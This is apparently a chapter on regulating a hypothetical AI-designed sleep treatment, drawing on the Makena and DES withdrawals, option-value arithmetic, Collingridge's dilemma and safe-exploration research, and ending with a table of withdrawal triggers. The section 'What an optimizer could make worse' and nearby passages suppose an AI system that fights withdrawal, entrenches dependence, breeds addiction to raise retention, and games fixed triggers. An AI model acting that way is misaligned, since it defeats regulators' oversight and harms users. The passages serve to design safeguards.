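Makena was an injection intended to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a small study, using the same kind of early approval it later gave aducanumab. The study meant to confirm the benefit found none. In 2020 the FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing the approval.

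The manufacturer, Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. Both sides presented, members of the public spoke, and outside advisers voted. The FDA official who presided then wrote a report with her recommendation, and both sides had until March 2023 to respond. The commissioner and the chief scientist withdrew the approval that April, two and a half years after the original proposal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). The FDA acknowledged that some of the drug was already in circulation.

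Fortune (2023) reported that this was the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. In every earlier case, the company had withdrawn the drug voluntarily once the agency made its intention clear. Voluntary withdrawal is quick when a company has other products and a reputation to protect. A company that depends on one product has more reason to fight withdrawal, and an AI system whose goal was to keep its proposal in use would also have more reason to fight.

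A hearing protects patients from losing a good drug by mistake. But Makena stayed on sale throughout the dispute, even though it could cause blood clots and depression and no longer had a proven benefit. A regulator of novel outcomes could instead suspend an approval as soon as the confirming study failed, and let the sponsor argue for restoring it.

### Diethylstilbestrol

With some drugs, even an immediate withdrawal would come too late. From the 1940s, American doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen, to prevent miscarriage. In 1953, a controlled trial in Chicago found that DES did not prevent miscarriage, but many doctors kept prescribing it.

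In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston described eight young women with a vaginal cancer that is very rare at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, while none of the mothers of 32 comparable women had. Later that year the FDA told doctors to stop giving the drug to pregnant women, but that could not help the daughters already born. About one in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the cancer, and many more had trouble carrying a pregnancy.

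Herbst's team could find the cause from eight patients because the cancer was so rare. If DES had slightly increased a common disease, as Vioxx did, the link might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Regulators already had a reason to withdraw DES in 1953, because it did not work. Doing so would have protected children born over the next 18 years from a danger that no one yet knew about.

A lack of benefit should likewise be enough to end a trial of the sleep treatment. Researchers would also have to follow the volunteers' children into adulthood, and excluding pregnant women at first would be safer.

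### How often companies finish follow-up studies

The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further studies. For drugs it approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments (31%) by 2013. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, reports on a different group, the studies the FDA legally required in its 2008 financial year. By September 2014, companies had fulfilled 45% of those, and the FDA had released them from another 22%.

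The record has not clearly improved. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* covers required studies up to September 30, 2024. Of the 316 studies the agency required in the 2018 financial year, companies had fulfilled 35% and were late on 24%. The FDA had released companies from another 20%, which it does when a study is no longer feasible or useful, or when the company has given up the drug. Nearly all the rest were on schedule or awaiting the agency's decision.

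Of all required studies still open in 2024, 30% were behind schedule or had ended early. The share was 17% for studies meant to confirm an early approval and 41% for studies in children. The rate for children's studies is a worrying precedent for an outcome whose worst effects might fall on children. Companies also have to report progress every year, and 101 of the 750 reports due in the 2024 financial year had not arrived by the end of that year.

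Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*, describes a more encouraging analysis by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues. They found that, by the end of 2023, companies had completed 76 of 88 follow-up trials (86%) for drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. The two results are not directly comparable because the FDA counts every required study, including animal studies and studies not yet due to start, while Siebert and colleagues counted only clinical trials of safety or effectiveness.

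One understandable reason for delay is that patients who can get a drug from their doctor may not want to risk getting a placebo in a trial. But a company that already sells a drug also has little to gain from a study that could end its sales. Congress has therefore let the FDA require that a confirming trial be under way before it grants an early approval.

Europe goes further by making its conditional approvals expire after a year unless the regulator renews them. Even so, a drug can remain conditionally approved for years. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* examined 26 cancer drugs and found that the last follow-up deadline was typically about four years after approval, and more than five years for nine of the drugs.

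### The value of waiting

Withdrawal is slow and sometimes useless, so a regulator has a reason to delay steps it could not reverse. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained this reason mathematically in 1974, and Claude Henry did so independently that year.

Suppose a country could adopt the sleep treatment permanently. This would be worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −120 with probability 0.4. The expected value of adopting it at once is

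0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12.

That is positive, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favors going ahead. But suppose people could learn within one period whether the result would be good or bad, and that gains one period later count for only 0.9 as much. They would then adopt the treatment only if the news was good. Waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54.

Waiting is better by 42 because it lets people avoid the loss of 120. If they learn nothing while waiting, the advantage disappears, because they face the same gamble one period later and its value falls to 0.9 × 12, or 10.8.

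Even weak evidence can justify the delay. Suppose a trial reveals the harm, if there is any, with probability q and never raises a false alarm. Waiting for its result is then worth 0.9 × (12 + 48q), which is more than 12 whenever q is above 1/36, or about 3%. But someone could use this argument to justify one delay after another, so a regulator should have a separate reason to expect useful evidence from each new delay.

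People also learn little just by waiting, because somebody has to try the treatment. If 1% of the country adopted it permanently, and their experience revealed the answer, the total would be

0.01 × 12 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 99 = 53.58.

A trial on 1% of people is almost as good as learning the effects without any risk. This is true only if the trial can show what would happen to everyone, which it often can't for social effects.

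The comparison changes if the country can undo the step. If it could adopt the treatment at once, learn within one period whether it was bad and, if so, abandon it at a total loss of x, the expected value would be 60 − 0.4x. Adopting immediately would then be better than waiting whenever x was below 15.

The main objection is that waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since tired drivers may kill people during the delay. A fair calculation has to include such losses, and the simple discount of 0.9 may not do so. The example also assumes that people know the probabilities and agree on the scores of 100 and −120. If their values are unsettled, they also need to learn how to score the result.

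### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem for anyone who hopes to learn first and act later, now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. For example, nobody in 1900 could have foreseen the suburbs and smog that cars would bring, and by the time people understood these effects, they had built whole cities around driving.

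The faster use grows, the more people will have been exposed by the time a delayed harm appears. Suppose the sleep treatment starts with 1,000 users, the number doubles every year, and a serious harm appears after five years of use. When the first users fall ill, there will be 32,000 users. If the harm takes 20 years to appear, as it did for some daughters of women who took DES, there will be about a billion. If the number doubled only every five years, there would be 2,000 users when the five-year harm appeared.

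Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem and recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Staged approval follows this advice by slowing a technology's spread until there is evidence about its effects. It cannot remove the dilemma completely, because small trials do not reveal effects that appear only at scale.

### A formal definition of reversibility

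Computer scientists have tried to define exactly what makes a trial reversible. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) considered an agent, such as a robot helicopter, that has to learn by trying things. They modeled its surroundings as a set of states, with a probability that each action will lead from one state to another. Many learning methods assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and so recover from any mistake, but a helicopter cannot recover from a crash. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) calls conditions that an agent can never leave "fatal states".

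Moldovan and Abbeel require the agent to be able to come home. Before it starts, it needs a plan for exploring and a plan for returning. Someone may recall it at an unpredictable time T. If S is the state it has reached by then, the exploration is safe when

P(the return plan leads from S to the home state) ≥ δ.

The user chooses the safety level δ. A value of 0.99 means the agent must have at least a 99% chance of getting home. This probability accounts for both bad luck and the agent's uncertainty about how its surroundings work.

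The definition applies to whole plans because the safety of an action often depends on what the agent does next. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, a safe plan and a disastrous one begin with the same action. Similarly, a volunteer could recover fully after taking the sleep treatment for a month, but lose the ability to sleep after taking it for ten years. Approving "a daily tablet" would allow both courses of treatment.

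Researchers also need to know which treatment will reverse a harm, not just that one exists. Suppose doctors are sure that one of two drugs will restore normal sleep and the other will make the loss permanent, but don't know which is which. Every volunteer could be cured, but a doctor who has to choose one drug has only a 50% chance of choosing the right one. By Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, a trial at a safety level of 99% could not begin until researchers had identified the right drug.

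The full test can take a computer too long to run. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check, so their method sometimes refuses explorations that would have been safe. A regulator with limited staff might have to make the same compromise.

An outcome can also be reversible but terrible while it lasts. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested checks for safety and reversibility, separately and together, with a simulated rover on Martian terrain. One version avoided dangerous ground but didn't check whether it could return, and it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Another checked only whether it could return, and it treated every place as reachable, including dangerous ones. A version that checked both explored more than 80% of the ground it could safely reach.

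A regulator would also have to consider how many trials it approves. If each of 100 changes that look permanent has an independent 99% chance of being reversible, the chance that all 100 can be reversed is about 37%. A society also has no fixed state to return to. A country whose people had gone without sleep for 20 years could not go back to the year it started, so the regulator would have to decide in advance what later situation would count as equally good.

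### Physical, institutional and psychological irreversibility

An outcome can become irreversible in several ways, and each needs different monitoring.

A harm is physically irreversible when nobody knows how to restore the earlier condition. Death is the clearest case, and the damage from DES is another. If the sleep treatment destroyed the part of the brain that controls sleep, stopping the tablets would not bring sleep back.

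Institutional irreversibility means that people could physically go back, but laws, contracts, jobs or businesses make it too difficult. Environmental law requires agencies to list some commitments of this kind, as an earlier section explained. Suppose 120 of a hospital's 200 nurses stop sleeping and work 60 hours a week instead of 40. If they all went back to 40, the hospital would lose 2,400 hours a week, the work of 60 full-time nurses. It might not be able to hire that many, even if all 120 volunteers could fall asleep that night.

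Psychological irreversibility means that people no longer want to go back. They may have good reason, having found that the new life is better. But they may also have acquired adaptive preferences, or the treatment may have changed their judgement directly. Monitoring is hardest here because contented people do not complain, and most systems for withdrawing a product depend on complaints.

To return, people need all three obstacles to be absent. Suppose there is a 95% chance that their bodies can recover. If so, there is a 70% chance that employers and governments will make it possible, and if that happens too, a 60% chance that people will still want it. The chance that they actually return is

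0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.40.

A sponsor that had tested only the physical effects could truthfully describe the treatment as 95% reversible.

### What an optimizer could make worse

A capable optimizer could increase all three kinds of irreversibility. The physical risk may be the easiest to reduce, because an AI system that can design the sleep treatment might also be able to design an antidote. A regulator could require the sponsor to test the antidote before anyone takes the tablets for long.

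The institutional risk is harder to control. Suppose an AI system's score depends on how many people keep using its products. Making it inconvenient to stop may be the best way to raise that score. The system could arrange hospital rosters that work only if nobody sleeps, or help employers design jobs that fill the extra hours, and each arrangement might look like good service. Vioxx was fairly easy to give up because patients could take another painkiller, but a hospital that had organized every shift around the treatment would have no such substitute.

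AI systems can also become hard to withdraw in this way. The American government forced two AI models out of use in June 2026. That interruption lasted less than three weeks, but a longer one could be much more disruptive once hospitals or power companies relied on such a model.

Scoring by continued use can also select for psychological irreversibility. Suppose 90% of users stay with a treatment that is good for them, and 99% stay with one that is addictive. An optimizer that maximizes retention will select the addictive one, even if nobody asked for addiction.

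The safest remedy is to exclude continued use from the optimizer's score. This would not stop a sponsor from profiting when people cannot quit, so the regulator would also have to test whether they can. Moldovan and Abbeel's condition is insufficient here because it requires only that the agent be able to return when someone recalls it. An optimizer could preserve that ability while making sure that nobody wanted to use it.

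### Withdrawal conditions for the sleep treatment

The regulator could set the following conditions before the start of the trial described earlier, in which 4,000 residents of one town take the tablets. The numbers are illustrative, and independent monitors would check the conditions.

| What the monitors check | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and permanent injuries | Any case that doctors cannot clearly attribute to something else | No new volunteers, and no one takes another dose until an independent committee has reviewed the case |
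| Ability to sleep again | In a group of 400 volunteers who stop for four weeks, 12 or more cannot sleep normally by the end | The trial ends |
| Willingness to stop | More than 10% of those chosen for the four-week break refuse it | No expansion until independent interviewers find out why |
| Considered preference | After the break, fewer than half want to resume | The trial ends |
| Dependence of employers | A hospital or business cannot operate for a week with all its staff sleeping | No new volunteers there until it can |
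| Benefit | Accidents have not fallen after two years, compared with similar towns | The trial ends, even if no harm has appeared |
| Reporting | The sponsor is more than 30 days late with a required report | No new volunteers; after 90 days, the trial ends |
| Expiry | Three years have passed | Permission ends unless the regulator renews it |

The monitors would choose a new group of 400 at random every six months, and volunteers would agree to this before joining. If only 1% of users had lost the ability to sleep, a group would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the trigger of 12 cases. If 5% had lost it, the chance would be about 98%.

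Stopping the tablets suddenly might be dangerous, so a regulator ending the trial could bar new users immediately and give existing users a medical schedule for stopping, unless another dose was the greater danger. The sponsor would pay a deposit in advance to cover medical care, lost wages and temporary staff. Because nurses in the trial hand out one tablet at a time, people would have no large supply left at home.

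An optimizer that designs the treatment can exploit fixed conditions by aiming for results just short of each trigger. The regulator could keep some of the exact measurements secret, as with the tests before approval. It should also keep the power to stop the trial for harms not on the list. Loosening a condition should be harder than tightening one and should need the consent of people outside the trial, because the volunteers and the officials who approved it may have reasons to let it continue.

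Some of the monitoring would have to continue after the treatment stopped. If the regulator ended the trial after two years, researchers would still need to examine the volunteers for decades. They would also need to examine any children the volunteers had during or after the trial until the children were at least 25. The sponsor might have gone out of business by then, so its deposit should cover the full cost of these examinations from the start.
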